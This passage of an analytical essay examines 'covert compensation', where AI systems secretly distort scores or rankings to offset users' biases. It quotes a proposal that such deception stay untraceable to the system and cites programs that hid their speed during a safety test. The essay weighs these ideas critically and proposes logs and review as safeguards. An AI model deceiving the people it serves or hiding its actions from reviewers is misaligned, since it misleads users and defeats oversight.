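LinkedIn could have chosen a different target. Suppose women make up half of all candidates but only 20 per cent of those who meet the criteria for a particular search. LinkedIn's rule puts about 20 women in the first 100 places, whereas a rule based on all candidates would put 50 there. Geyik and colleagues note that a law or a voluntary commitment could also supply the target. They cite LinkedIn's aim of creating economic opportunity and its customers' interest in finding diverse candidates, and they recommend building agreement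 among the product, legal, public relations, engineering and AI teams. The weight criterion does not help choose between these targets, because it compares G only with H, and either target would outweigh a recruiter's prejudice.

LinkedIn corrected its own ranking, left the facts in each profile alone, and described the method publicly, so the method is not covert compensation. Offsetting a recruiter's bias would take a larger adjustment. Suppose a recruiter contacts one in five of the men he sees but only one in ten of the women. If the list shows 60 men and 40 women, matching their shares of the qualified candidates, he contacts 12 men and 4 women. To bring women up to 40 per cent of the people he contacts, the system would have to show him about 57 women and 43 men.

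Companies have also chosen goals of this kind for image generators. In July 2022, OpenAI changed DALL·E 2 so that a prompt that gives no race or gender, such as "firefighter", would produce a wider range of people. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* explained the purpose but described the method only as a technique applied "at the system level". One user then entered the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman" and "black". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reported that the system appeared to be adding these words to some prompts without telling users.

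Google had a more public failure with its Gemini chatbot. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, announced that Google had paused Gemini's generation of images of people, three weeks after launching the feature, because some images were inaccurate or offensive. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports that Google had tried to show a range of people but had not allowed for cases "that should clearly not show a range". Google attributed the failure to how it had tuned the feature (Michigan Public, 2024), so there is less evidence of hidden changes to prompts than for DALL·E 2.

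Both companies were correcting a model's output or a user's request, not a decision the user later made. Someone who asks for a firefighter may have no bias, since the bias can come from the model's training data.

The image cases, however, show why it is risky to weigh a goal as a whole rather than request by request. A user who types "firefighter" has left race and gender open, so varying them takes little away from what the user wanted. But a user who asks for the soldiers of a particular medieval army has largely settled who should appear, and the same adjustment would spoil the picture. The goal of showing diverse people has the same weight in both cases, but the loss to the user is much larger in the second.

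It is also hard to tell how far OpenAI achieved its goal. In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely after the change to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. This could mean a rise from 2 to 24 per cent or from 8 to 96. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* describes tests in which 20 DALL·E images of "a successful person" did not show a diverse set of people.

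### Whether adjusted lists change hiring decisions

LinkedIn's test measured what recruiters saw and how many messages they sent, not whom they hired. Two experiments tested whether adjusted lists change people's choices, but both used online crowd workers instead of recruiters.

In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) varied the number of women in a list of eight fictional profiles. Participants read the profiles and ranked the four people they would recommend to a friend. The researchers assigned male and female names at random, so that qualifications couldn't explain a preference for one gender. For each of 14 occupations, 100 people saw a list with two women, 100 saw one with four, and 100 saw one with six.

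When half the candidates were women, participants showed no significant gender bias in 10 of the 14 occupations. Women received about 50 per cent of the recommendations for plumber, although they make up 3.5 per cent of plumbers. They received 53 per cent for software engineer and 47 per cent for orthopaedic surgeon.

Participants favoured women as obstetrician-gynaecologists (60 per cent) and nannies (58 per cent). They slightly favoured men as dermatologists and urologists, where women received 45 and 47 per cent. The preference for female obstetrician-gynaecologists was especially strong. Without any bias, only one or two participants in 100 would have chosen four women, but 16 did.

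Participants choosing plumbers and software engineers showed no bias with any mix of candidates, although with 100 people per list, the researchers could have missed a small one. Participants chose women roughly as often as they saw them, so a balanced list can help women in male-dominated occupations even when the person choosing needs no correction.

Peng and colleagues conclude that no mix of candidates could fully correct the bias in people's choices of nannies and obstetrician-gynaecologists. But they measure bias by how far those choices depart from the mix on the list. By that measure, a recruiter who prefers men remains biased even if the system shows enough extra women to cancel the effect. A developer who practises compensation cares about the final choice. If people choose women 45 per cent of the time from a balanced list of dermatologists, adding women would probably bring the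 figure closer to half. A persistent preference doesn't rule out G, but the system would have to keep adjusting the list.

The right adjustment may also differ between recruiters. In some occupations, male and female participants had opposite preferences that cancelled out in the total. A system that adjusted every list the same way would push some of them further from the goal.

The preference may sometimes deserve respect. Participants often explained that a friend would prefer a female obstetrician-gynaecologist. If the patients' wishes should prevail, as Swaminathan thinks the voters' should, there may be nothing to correct. A developer whose G is gender balance would at least have to count those wishes as a serious reason against correction.

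In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) changed the order of the list instead of its composition. They took candidates from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked 1,079 participants to choose four out of ten for each of three jobs. Some participants saw lists of seven men and three women, and others saw the same lists with the genders swapped. The candidates appeared in TaskRabbit's order, in random order, or in an order adjusted with LinkedIn's method. The researchers told participants that an algorithm had ranked the candidates by criteria that included their likelihood of being hired and completing the task. This was only partly true for those who saw the adjusted order, which makes the experiment a mild form of covert correction.

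The percentages below are women's share of participants' choices from the lists with three women.

| Job | First choice, TaskRabbit order | First choice, random order | First choice, adjusted order | All four choices, TaskRabbit order | All four choices, adjusted order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3 | 22.0 | 27.7 | 23.3 | 28.5 |
| Event staffing | 15.6 | 22.3 | 28.7 | 29.9 | 32.4 |
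| Shopping | 20.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 28.5 | 32.9 |

The adjusted order brought women's share of first choices close to 30 per cent, their share of the candidates. But random order alone produced half to two thirds of the improvement. That part came from removing TaskRabbit's order, which had placed most of the women near the bottom, not from offsetting any bias in the participants. The adjustment affected participants' four choices taken together much less, so it mainly moved women up among the people participants chose.

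The adjustment was somewhat stronger than LinkedIn's published rule. Sühr and colleagues placed the women second, fourth and sixth, whereas the rule would have placed them third, fifth and eighth based on the same scores. LinkedIn's rule might therefore have had a smaller effect.

Its effect also depended on the candidates. In one set, where the women had completed far fewer tasks than most of the men, the women's share of first choices for moving jobs rose only from 4.8 to 12.3 per cent. This might be a failure if G is equal representation, but not if G is hiring the most experienced person.

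Some participants were already making their own corrections. In a sample of 100 written comments, about 12 per cent described trying to balance the genders. A few people knowingly favoured one gender for one job and made up for it in another. A system that examined each job separately would count two biases, even though the person meant the choices to balance. If it corrected only the choice that disadvantaged women, it would leave men worse off overall.

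## Minimal intervention

The fourth criterion lets the developer use only as much compensation as achieving G takes, because even a goal that far outweighs the user's own does not justify every way of reaching it. The developer could measure the amount of compensation by the size of the distortion, the number of cases the system distorts, how false the doctor's resulting beliefs are, or how much control over the decision the doctor loses. Reducing one of these often increases another, and Swaminathan and Danks don't say which matters most.

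### Size and falsity

In the severity example, the doctor reads one group's scores 2 points low and treats patients from 6 upwards. The smallest correction raises that group's 6s and 7s to 8 and leaves all other scores unchanged.

The smallest correction gives the doctor less accurate estimates than adding 2 points to every score. Patients at 6, 7 and 8 all appear on the screen as 8s, and he takes them all for 6s. He can't tell which of them is sickest, which matters if he can treat only one of them today. With one patient at each score from 5 to 8, the smallest correction changes the scores by 3 points in total and leaves his estimates wrong by 5 points in total. Adding 2 to every score changes the scores by 8 points in total and makes his estimates exactly right.

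For the doctor who reads scores correctly but requires an 8 from this group, the smallest correction is instead the less misleading one. He needs the same adjustments before he will treat the patients at 6 and 7, but he believes the scores on the screen, so every added point makes his estimate worse. The smallest correction misleads him by 3 points in total, while adding 2 to everyone misleads him by 8. A developer who wants to cause as little false belief as possible therefore has to know whether the bias is an error or a value, and often can't tell from past decisions.

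Both doctors also falsely believe that the number on the screen is the system's actual estimate. Making the adjustment smaller doesn't correct this belief. The developer can reduce the deception only by altering fewer scores or by telling the doctors about the alterations.

### When the score becomes an order

Altering fewer scores can take more control away from the doctor. Suppose his habit is irregular. Of 100 patients from the group, 50 have a true score of 7 and 50 have a true score of 5. At each score, he reads half the patients' scores as 2 points lower than they are and the other half accurately.

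With unadjusted scores, he mistakes 25 of the 50 patients at 7 for 5s and wrongly sends them home, but makes no other errors. If the system adds 1 point to every score, he treats all 50 patients at 7, since even the ones he misreads look like 6s to him. But the patients at 5 now appear as 6s, and he needlessly treats the 25 whom he reads accurately. He still makes 25 errors, though this is an improvement if a missed treatment is worse than a needless one.

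If the system instead adds 1 point only to the patients at 7, the errors disappear.

| What the system does | Scores altered | Wrongly untreated | Needlessly treated | Patients whose treatment depends on the doctor's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Adds 1 to everyone | 100 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Adds 1 to every 7 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 1 to the 7s he is about to misread | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

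When the system raises every 7, the doctor sees 50 patients at 8 and 50 at 5. He treats everyone at 8 and nobody at 5, whether or not he takes off 2 points, so his reading of the number no longer affects anyone's treatment. The number looks like a measure of severity but works as an instruction to treat or not. The system can choose the right numbers to raise only because it has already decided who should be treated.

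If the system could also predict which patients the doctor was about to misread, it would have to alter only 25 scores, fewer than under any other rule that prevents all the errors. But the doctor would have no more control than before, because the system intervenes whenever he is about to disagree with it.

The bail study gave a reason to correct people only in cases where they do worse than the system. But the more precisely the system selects those cases, the less control the person has over the decision they supposedly make. This should worry even someone who cares only about patients, because a doctor whose reading no longer affects the diagnosis can't catch the system's mistakes.

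A printed recommendation to treat would carry the same message as the 8 without misreporting anything, and the doctor could knowingly reject it.

### Putting a price on distortion

A learning system won't necessarily find the smallest correction. The one-step model of the doctor rewards interference and treats exaggeration as a single action, regardless of its size, so a large distortion earns the same reward as a small one. A system trained this way has no incentive to meet the fourth criterion.

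The developer could supply one by charging the system for each point of distortion. Suppose that a patient is at 7, and that the doctor usually takes off 2 points but one time in five takes off 3. A reported 8 gets her treated 80 per cent of the time, while a reported 9 always does. Keep the model's rewards of 2 points for proper treatment, −1 for a failed attempt and 0 for leaving the score alone, and let λ be the charge per point. The average rewards are

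- reporting 7: 0
- reporting 8: 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 − λ = 1.4 − λ
- reporting 9: 2 − 2λ.

The system does best by reporting a 9 if λ is below 0.6, an 8 if λ is between 0.6 and 1.4, and the truth if λ is above 1.4. When λ is 0, as in the original model, the system prefers a 9 to an 8 but has no reason to prefer a 9 to a 10.

The fourth criterion is ambiguous in such a case. A 9 is the lowest report that always gets the patient treated, and an 8 is the lowest that usually does, so either could count as the minimum needed to achieve G. A developer who insists on certainty will have the system report a 9 every time, which overstates the score more than necessary on days when an 8 would be enough.

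### Whether honesty would have worked

A system may deceive only as a last resort, however small the deception. In her thesis, Swaminathan derives this requirement from the fourth condition, since a system searching for the least deceptive method would choose an honest one if it found any that worked. In the 2024 list, the fourth condition limits compensation instead of deception, so the requirement no longer follows from it. A developer who used that list as a checklist could therefore miss the requirement, because the list doesn't include it separately.

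The claim that other remedies have often failed has weak support. The three works Swaminathan and Danks cite concern how doctors think about race, how people report bad news on software projects, and whistleblowing in medicine. Swaminathan adds that reporting biased colleagues has proved difficult, and that education and grievance committees work too slowly. She may be right, but none of this shows whether honest advice on a screen would change the doctor's decisions.

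Swaminathan also concedes that if a user is unaware of his biases, wants the best for the people affected and is open to learning, the system can often work transparently, and that transparency is then enough. Many doctors who misread patients without knowing it presumably fit this description, which would leave covert correction mainly for doctors who know they are biased or who won't listen.

Swaminathan and Danks object that training people out of their biases also interferes with autonomy, because it tries to make their values more like everyone else's. This is true of some training, but a doctor can reject what he hears in a training session, which he can't do with an adjustment he doesn't know about. If his bias is an error, such as reading scores as 2 points lower than they are, training doesn't have to change his values.

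It is also unclear how well an honest method has to work before it rules out deception. Suppose a note on the screen would persuade the doctor to treat 15 of the 25 patients he would otherwise send home. If reaching the goal means treating everyone who needs it, the note fails, and the developer may deceive him about all 25. A more scrupulous developer would use the note first and covertly adjust the score only for the other 10. The developer would have to identify those 10 in advance, and a doctor who has just read about his own habits may be quicker to notice the adjustment. In either case, deception gets only 10 more patients treated than the note alone would.

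### Evidence on open methods

People sometimes accept bad advice because they have too little time to think. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested this by asking 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, with help from an AI system. In 8 of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a correct prediction. Participants rejected this false advice 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds per case, and 67 per cent when they had 25 seconds.

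A second experiment with 479 people was less encouraging. Some participants got 25 seconds when the system was unsure of its prediction and 10 seconds when it was confident. Some of these were also told whether the system's confidence was low or high. Overall accuracy was between 61 and 62 per cent in every group, including the people who worked without the system. Extra time combined with the confidence information helped only when the system was both unsure and wrong. In those cases, participants who got both were right 43.8 per cent of the time, compared with 36 to 38 per cent for the others who saw the system's advice. People who saw no advice were right 61.8 per cent of the time, so the combination made up only a small part of the difference.

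The bias in these experiments was excessive reliance on the system. A doctor who has undertreated a group of patients for years has a different bias and may need a different intervention than 15 more seconds.

Developers can also hide the trait that triggers a bias. If a recruiter marks down applicants from one group, the system can remove names and photographs from every application and tell him that it has done so. The system doesn't have to say anything false, and the recruiter doesn't have to make an effort to overcome his bias. Hiding the trait is less useful for a doctor who meets his patients, but it could help a specialist who reviews scans or records remotely.

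But hiding a trait can backfire. In *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015), Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon studied French firms that had volunteered to be randomly assigned résumés with or without names. The firms were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when the résumés had no names. Firms that volunteer may be unusually well disposed towards such candidates, and without names they could not make allowances for weaknesses in those candidates' records.

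A system can intervene less often without hiding anything. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) designed a system that offers advice only when it is likely to help. In a large experiment, people made significantly better decisions with this system than with one that gave advice in every case. They also responded more positively to its advice.

*Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) reports the most relevant experiment for a developer who wants to tell the doctor about his bias. Participants judged whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The researchers inferred each participant's decision rules from a small number of answers, let the participant revise them, and used the rules to estimate and compare how likely the participant and the AI system were to be right about each new case. One group saw both estimates. For the other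 groups, the system used the estimates to decide when to ask participants for their own answer first, or when to withhold its recommendation.

Participants who saw the estimates were right 75.8 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 76.7 and 75.4 per cent with the less direct methods, 72.1 per cent for people without help and 70 per cent for the AI system alone. Openly telling people when they were likely to be wrong therefore worked about as well as the less direct methods. About a third of those who saw the estimates said they followed whichever was higher, but a quarter said they ignored them. A biased doctor could easily belong to that quarter, particularly if the estimate concerned his treatment of one racial group rather than his skill at guessing incomes.

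At least some doctors change their minds in response to honest advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American physicians watched a video of a patient with possible heart trouble, played by either a white man or a Black woman using the same script. The physicians answered four questions about risk and treatment. After each answer, they got help from the 2023 version of GPT-4, a language model, and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 47 to 65 per cent for the white man and from 63 to 80 per cent for the Black woman.

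The advice improved the physicians' decisions but did not close the gap between the two patients, which was 16 points before the advice and 15 after it. The physicians did better with the Black patient, in contrast to an earlier study with the same videos. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching, or that physician bias may not be consistent.

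A developer who relied on the earlier study and covertly raised the Black patient's score would have been correcting decisions about the patient who was already getting better ones. Honest advice helped both patients about equally, and nobody had to predict whom the physicians would misjudge, which is a considerable advantage when the evidence of bias is uncertain.

The trial used only one case. Every physician received the advice, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second chance to answer. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, a review that discusses the trial, concludes that AI's role in reducing physicians' bias "remains uncertain".

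### General and case-by-case disclosure

A developer who thinks honest advice is too weak could keep the adjustment and tell the doctor about it. The developer could either disclose in general that the system raises some scores to offset the habits of the people reading them, or disclose case by case by marking each raised score.

The distinction comes from the ethics of nudging. In *The Ethics of Nudge*, the philosopher Luc Bovens (2008) observed that the psychological mechanisms behind many nudges "typically work better in the dark". If a school tells students that it has rearranged the cafeteria to improve their diets, the new arrangement may influence them less. Bovens distinguished between disclosing a type of influence and making each instance, or token, of it transparent. *Transparency and nudging* explains that a government could state in public records that it uses nudges without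 making sure that people can spot one, or it could make each nudge transparent when people encounter it. Bovens favours a demanding standard, under which a watchful person should in principle be able to unmask every instance.

*Notes on the limits of nudge ethics* describes a nudge as non-transparent if the people it affects can't unmask it, meaning they can't work out who is behind it, what it is for, or how it works. When the doctor sees a false 9, he can't work out any of these. General disclosure would tell him who adjusts the scores and why, but he still couldn't tell whether the 9 in front of him had been adjusted.

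Full case-by-case disclosure would turn the covert correction into open advice. If the screen shows "9, raised from 7", the doctor has the honest score of 7 and a hint that he is expected to misread it, which makes the 9 itself redundant.

General disclosure leaves the individual scores false, and the doctor may start compensating for the adjustment, as the runner might with her app. In the example with 100 patients, suppose the system raises every 7 to an 8 and the doctor responds by subtracting 1 more point from each score. The 25 patients at 7 whom he already misreads would look like 5s to him again, so the system would have to report their scores as 9 to get them treated.

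Telling the doctor about the adjustment also differs from letting him resist it. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that people may be able to resist a nudge that is not transparent. For example, a doctor who examines each patient before looking at the screen could keep his own view without knowing that the score had been adjusted. A colleague who knows about the adjustment but can't see the original scores may have less control than he does. The developer could give the doctor both knowledge and control by letting him click on any score to see the unadjusted figure. This would meet Bovens's standard, and the correction might keep some of its effect because a busy doctor won't check every score.

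Experiments suggest that some nudges still work when people are told about them. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments someone would want if too ill to decide. The form had certain answers selected by default. The researchers told participants about the defaults either before or after they completed it and let them revise their choices, but the defaults still influenced what people chose.

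Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found something similar in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018). A default amount increased people's contributions to reducing carbon emissions, and telling participants about the default's possible influence, its purpose or both did not significantly weaken the effect. *Transparency and nudging* cautions that methodological problems limit what researchers can conclude from existing studies of disclosed nudges.

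Both experiments tested defaults, which can work without causing any false belief. Someone who knows that a form's answer was preselected may still leave it there because it saves effort or looks like a recommendation. A shaded score works only while the doctor treats it as unshaded, so these results don't show that it would still work if the doctor were told about the shading.

They do support a different design. The hospital could show the doctor an unaltered 7, tick the treatment on the order form in advance, and explain that it does this because doctors have sent similar patients home too often. He could untick the box if he knew that a clinic was already treating the patient. A doctor who deliberately held one group to a higher standard could untick it too, but the hospital would have a record of each time.

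## Reducing the harm that covert correction does

The fourth criterion limits how far the system may distort a score, and the fifth requires it to minimise the distortion's harmful side effects. Even a small distortion can have large side effects. An 8 that stays in a patient's file for years may do more harm than a 9 that only one doctor sees and that disappears once he orders the treatment.

Swaminathan calls this condition straightforward and takes it to mean that the bad consequences "do not significantly disrupt the normal cycle". That is a weaker requirement than minimising them, because a false score doesn't disrupt anything until someone relies on it. The condition also makes the AI system responsible for minimising the harm, but the system can't observe much of it, such as what the doctor comes to believe about a group of patients.

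### False lessons and false records

Swaminathan's hope that compensation will make users better decision-makers is hard to defend in the case of the doctor who reads one group's scores 2 points low, because each patient he treats seems to confirm his habit. If he later moves to a hospital whose system shows the true scores, he will be more confident than before when he sends home patients from that group who score 6 or 7.

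The doctor who requires a score of 8 from this group believes the 9, then finds that the patient is less ill than the score indicates. He may correctly conclude that the software's scores run high for this group. But if the system has exaggerated her symptoms, he could equally conclude that these patients exaggerate. The correction would then strengthen the prejudice that the developer wanted to offset.

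Swaminathan and Danks point to studies in which false information helped people learn. Some teaching software, for example, is designed to make mistakes so that pupils will correct it. But a pupil who corrects the software ends up knowing the right answer, whereas the doctor never finds out that there was anything to correct.

The correction can also mislead the hospital. Once it works, the doctor treats both groups alike, and a manager who checks his decisions sees no reason to retrain him. If the system raises only the 6s and 7s to 8, he makes the same decisions whether or not he is still biased, so nobody can tell from them when the correction has become unnecessary.

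Other people read the scores as well. In one of Swaminathan's examples, the system exaggerates symptoms in "the patient's digital record", which a nurse or a second doctor may open. Suppose the second doctor is unbiased and treats everyone at 6 or above. If the system has added 2 points to the whole group, she sees patients at 4 and 5 as 6s and 7s and treats them needlessly. If it has raised only the 6s and 7s, she treats the right people. The smallest correction therefore leads to fewer wrong decisions by other readers, whatever it does to the misreading doctor's estimates.

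The damage can spread beyond the hospital's staff. A patient who is told her score is 9 when it is really 7 may accept side effects that she would otherwise have refused. A developer who trains the next version of the system on the altered records will teach it that such patients are sicker than they are. Keeping the true score in the file and altering only what the biased doctor sees would protect other readers, but it would also make discovery more likely, because a nurse who has read the file may say "7" to a doctor who has just read "9".

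Altered scores also make it hard to tell who was responsible for a mistake. Suppose the system wrongly scores a patient at 7 instead of 5 and displays a 9, and the needless treatment injures her. The system's error and the developer's correction together caused the injury, because the doctor, who misreads scores, would have sent her home if he had seen the 7. Nobody can show this without a record of the original estimate. Investigators who see only the 9 will conclude that any doctor would have done the same. The developer can also say that the doctor made the decision, and Swaminathan and Danks write that the human "ultimately has the final say".

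### The escalation loop

Swaminathan and Danks warn that a user and an adaptive system may each respond to the other by compensating more. A user whom the system steers away from her own goals becomes frustrated and tries harder to reach them, so the system compensates more, and she tries harder still. Swaminathan and Danks give no numbers, but the severity scale can supply some.

The doctor who misreads scores has little reason to start such a loop, because his reading of the 9 agrees with what he finds. The doctor who demands an 8 from one group is more likely to start one. He treats other patients at 6, so he is in effect taking 2 points off the group's scores before deciding. Suppose the system always adds as much as he currently takes off, so both figures start at 2. Suppose also that he notices the group's scores run high and takes off a further half of what the system last added. He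 then takes off 2 + 1 = 3, and the system adds 3. Next he takes off 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, and both figures keep rising towards 4.

More generally, let s be the number of points the system adds in a given round, and k the fraction of the last shift that the doctor takes off in addition to his original 2. Then

next s = 2 + k × s.

If k is below 1, the shifts approach 2/(1 − k). If k is 1, meaning he subtracts the whole of the last shift, the shifts grow by 2 points each round without limit.

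| Round | Shift if k = 0.5 | Shift if k = 0.6 | Shift if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.92 | 6 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 4.35 | 8 |
| Limit | 4 | 5 | none |

Even with a fraction of one half, the shifts approach a limit only if the doctor recalculates his discount from scratch each time. If he adds half of each new shift to his existing discount, the shifts run 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 and keep growing without limit.

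The scale stops at 10, so the system can raise a 7 by only 3 points. As long as the doctor subtracts no more than 4 points, a displayed 10 still counts as at least a 6, and the patient gets treated. But if the system adds 4 points, it shows a 10 for everyone with a score of 6 or higher, and the doctor can no longer tell from the screen who is sickest.

Once he subtracts more than 4, no score is high enough for treatment, and he sends home every patient in the group, even those at a true 10. This happens from the fourth round if k is 0.6 and from the third if k is 1. Without any correction he would have treated everyone at 8 or above, so the loop can leave the sickest patients worse off than the bias alone did. A doctor who examines his patients would presumably still treat someone who was gravely ill, despite the system.

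Swaminathan recommends that the system respond to such a loop by carefully reducing its deception. A sudden return to honest scores could harm patients. If the doctor is subtracting 3.5 points when it happens, he counts a patient at 9 as a 5.5 and sends her home, although he would have treated her before the correction began. It would be safer never to let the shift rise above 2. With k at one half, his discount would then settle at 3. He would treat patients at 7, since 7 + 2 − 3 = 6, but not those at 6. The correction would help fewer people, but it would not escalate.

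### Discovery and trust

Swaminathan and Danks think an escalating loop may end when the user realises what the system is doing. Until then, they argue, compensation is unlikely to undermine trust, because people don't know about it. Afterwards, users may disregard the system entirely. Swaminathan compares this reaction to a "grim trigger", a game theory strategy in which a player responds to one betrayal by never cooperating again.

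The research they cite on "algorithm aversion", the reluctance to use algorithms known to be imperfect, dates from 2018 and 2020. It concerns algorithms that make mistakes, not ones that mislead people on purpose. One of the papers, by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, also found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly, which is a more hopeful result than a grim trigger would predict. A doctor who doesn't know that the system adjusts his scores has no such control.

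Later evidence gives more reason for concern. In the 2024 experiment on recognising cities, people who learned that the system was overconfident rejected more of its good advice. The Reddit users whom the Zurich researchers deceived reacted angrily in 2025. Athabasca University's *Principle E*, citing a 1998 work, notes that participants seldom complain to ethics committees, but their most common complaint involves "intensely negative reactions to being purposely misled". A doctor who had agreed in advance to occasional adjustments would have less cause to feel betrayed.

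Even a small chance of discovery can outweigh the benefit of covert correction. Suppose the correction helps a doctor treat 10 more patients properly each year, while the system's ordinary advice prevents 40 equally serious mistakes a year. If he discovers the deception and ignores the system for five years, he will make 200 mistakes that its ordinary advice would have prevented. The correction does more harm than good if the chance of discovery is above 5 per cent a year. If 19 colleagues whom the system never deceived also stop using it, the threshold falls to 0.25 per cent.

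### Keeping the deception untraceable

Swaminathan responds to the risk of discovery by recommending that any deceptive elements "remain subtle and cannot be traced back to the system". Subtlety can reduce harm, since a smaller shift may mislead people less, but making the deception untraceable reduces only the chance that anyone finds out.

It may also increase the harm. In her own account, the loop starts when the user can't trace his disappointing results to the system's deception. He keeps making worse and worse decisions, and the system deceives him more to make up for them.

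Errors also last longer if nobody can trace them. Suppose a faulty update makes the system add 4 points instead of 2, and two patients a week get treatment they don't need. Someone who compares the true and displayed scores every month will catch the fault after about nine patients at most. If nobody can make that comparison, the hospital may notice only that it is treating more people. If the fault goes uncorrected for two years, it will affect 208 patients.

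A developer who rewards a system for avoiding detection may lead it to hide more than he wanted. Swaminathan describes an experiment by Joel Lehman and colleagues in which a safety test was supposed to eliminate programs that replicated too fast. Instead, the programs began hiding their speed during the test. A system that lost points whenever a doctor noticed an adjustment might similarly learn to hide its adjustments from the people who check them.

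The system could hide an adjustment from the doctor but record it where an independent reviewer can see it. Psychological research and the care of people who can't make their own medical decisions both allow concealment with roughly this kind of independent review.

### Deception in psychological research

Researchers who want to deceive participants need an ethics board's approval. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* also requires that the study involve no more than minimal risk, and says deception is generally unacceptable if the board thinks participants might have declined had they known the study's true purpose. The guidance quotes the American Psychological Association's standards, which rule out deceiving people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

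Covertly changing who receives medical treatment would probably violate the first limit, because a mistake could seriously injure a patient. Covertly correcting the doctor who deliberately demands an 8 from one group would be a problem under the second, since he would presumably decline if he knew what the system was for.

Telling people about a deception afterwards, as research codes require, may not undo it. Oregon State University therefore distinguishes debriefing, which explains the study, from "dehoaxing", which convinces participants that what they believed was false. Someone who received a fake low score on a test may keep doubting his ability even after the researchers admit that they made the score up, so they may need to prove that it was fake. The hospital could show the doctor a list of his patients with the true score, the displayed score and his decision for each. The list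 would reveal his bias as well as the deception and give him a chance to learn, which the false scores had denied him.

The right to withdraw data would carry over only in part. A doctor can't withdraw a treatment he has already given, but he could ask the developer to delete the model of his habits.

Researchers may delay explaining the deception if participants could spoil the study by telling others. According to Oregon State University, the delay should be shorter when the risk is greater. A board may waive the explanation if it would do more harm than the deception. But under an older American Psychological Association principle, quoted in Athabasca University's *Principle H*, an investigator who delays or withholds the explanation takes on "a special responsibility to monitor the research" and to prevent damaging consequences. A developer who followed the advice to leave no trace would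 withhold the explanation and make monitoring harder.

### Covert medication

Care staff sometimes hide medicine in the food of a person who refuses it. The Care Quality Commission, England's regulator of health and social care, says this is likely to be appropriate only if the person lacks the capacity to understand what refusing would mean and the medicine is essential. Staff must also have tried the other options. People who have capacity may refuse a medicine even if their refusal seems unwise.

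Care staff, the prescriber and a relative or advocate must agree that covert medication is in the person's best interests. They must decide separately about each medicine, and again whenever the dose changes. They should give medicines covertly for as short a time as possible, schedule formal reviews, and record which medicines they gave this way and when. An NHS guideline from PrescQIPP likewise requires the practice to be time-limited and transparent.

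The biased doctor has capacity, and the correction is for someone else's benefit, so these rules don't permit deceiving him. But it would be strange to deceive him with fewer safeguards than the rules require. A developer could copy the rule about doses by requiring a new decision every time the system is about to add more points. Someone would then notice an escalating loop in its second round.

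Formal safeguards can fail in practice. The law firm Mills & Reeve reports that inspectors of one nursing home did not always find the required best-interests decisions in residents' records. Bevan Brittan's *The secret life of medication* quotes a judge's warning that the outside body supervising a care home may be "almost entirely dependent" on the home to tell it about changes.

The Court of Appeal's *Re A (Covert Medication)* (2024) describes a case in which nobody had planned how to end the concealment. A, a young woman with a mild learning disability and autism, needed hormone treatment to go through puberty but refused it. A judge moved her from her mother's home to a care home in 2019 and authorised covert medication in September 2020. From that December, staff offered her the tablets every day and, when she refused, crushed them into her food. The court hid this from her mother because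 it expected her mother to undermine the plan.

By 2022, A had gone through puberty. A new judge, Mr Justice Poole, told A's mother about the medication and ordered the authorities to plan a move to open treatment, but they never did. In 2024, A's specialist said that telling her would be like deliberately stepping on a landmine. Poole disagreed. He thought A would probably find out anyway, since it would take only "one person to make one mistake on one day", and that she would be better off learning the truth in a managed way. He also thought honesty gave the best chance of her taking the medicine willingly, though he doubted that she would. He concluded that before covert medication begins, people should ask how and when it will end.

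His worry about a slip was reasonable. Even if the chance of one were only 1 in 1,000 each day, the chance of at least one in three years would be about two in three. In fact, the secret lasted more than three years, until the authorities told A under his order.

Martin (2024), a clinical psychologist who observed the hearing that October, reports that A had been back home since July and was taking the hormones by choice. The main evidence for this came from A's mother, whose barrister said she had persuaded A within a day. A refused to meet the consultant in charge of her hormone treatment, so her GP was taking over.

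The case shows that some cooperation can survive disclosure, but it's hard to separate the effect of honesty from the effect of going home, which A had wanted for five years. The disclosure may not have caused her distrust of the consultant, since in January 2024, before she knew about the covert medication, she had told her solicitor that she would never trust any of the professionals. The concealment also reduced some people's trust in the court, even though they had no part in the case. Volunteers had been observing the open hearings without knowing that closed ones were also being held, and Martin (2024) writes that the case "shook our faith in open justice" in that court.

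### What the fifth criterion would need

To minimise the side effects of covert correction, a hospital would need safeguards that the software can't provide by itself. The first is a log of every altered score, which records the system's true score, the displayed score, the reason for the change and the doctor's decision. Everyone except the doctor concerned should see the true score. If a patient is harmed, investigators can then work out whether the system, the correction or the doctor was at fault, and find other patients affected by the same mistake.

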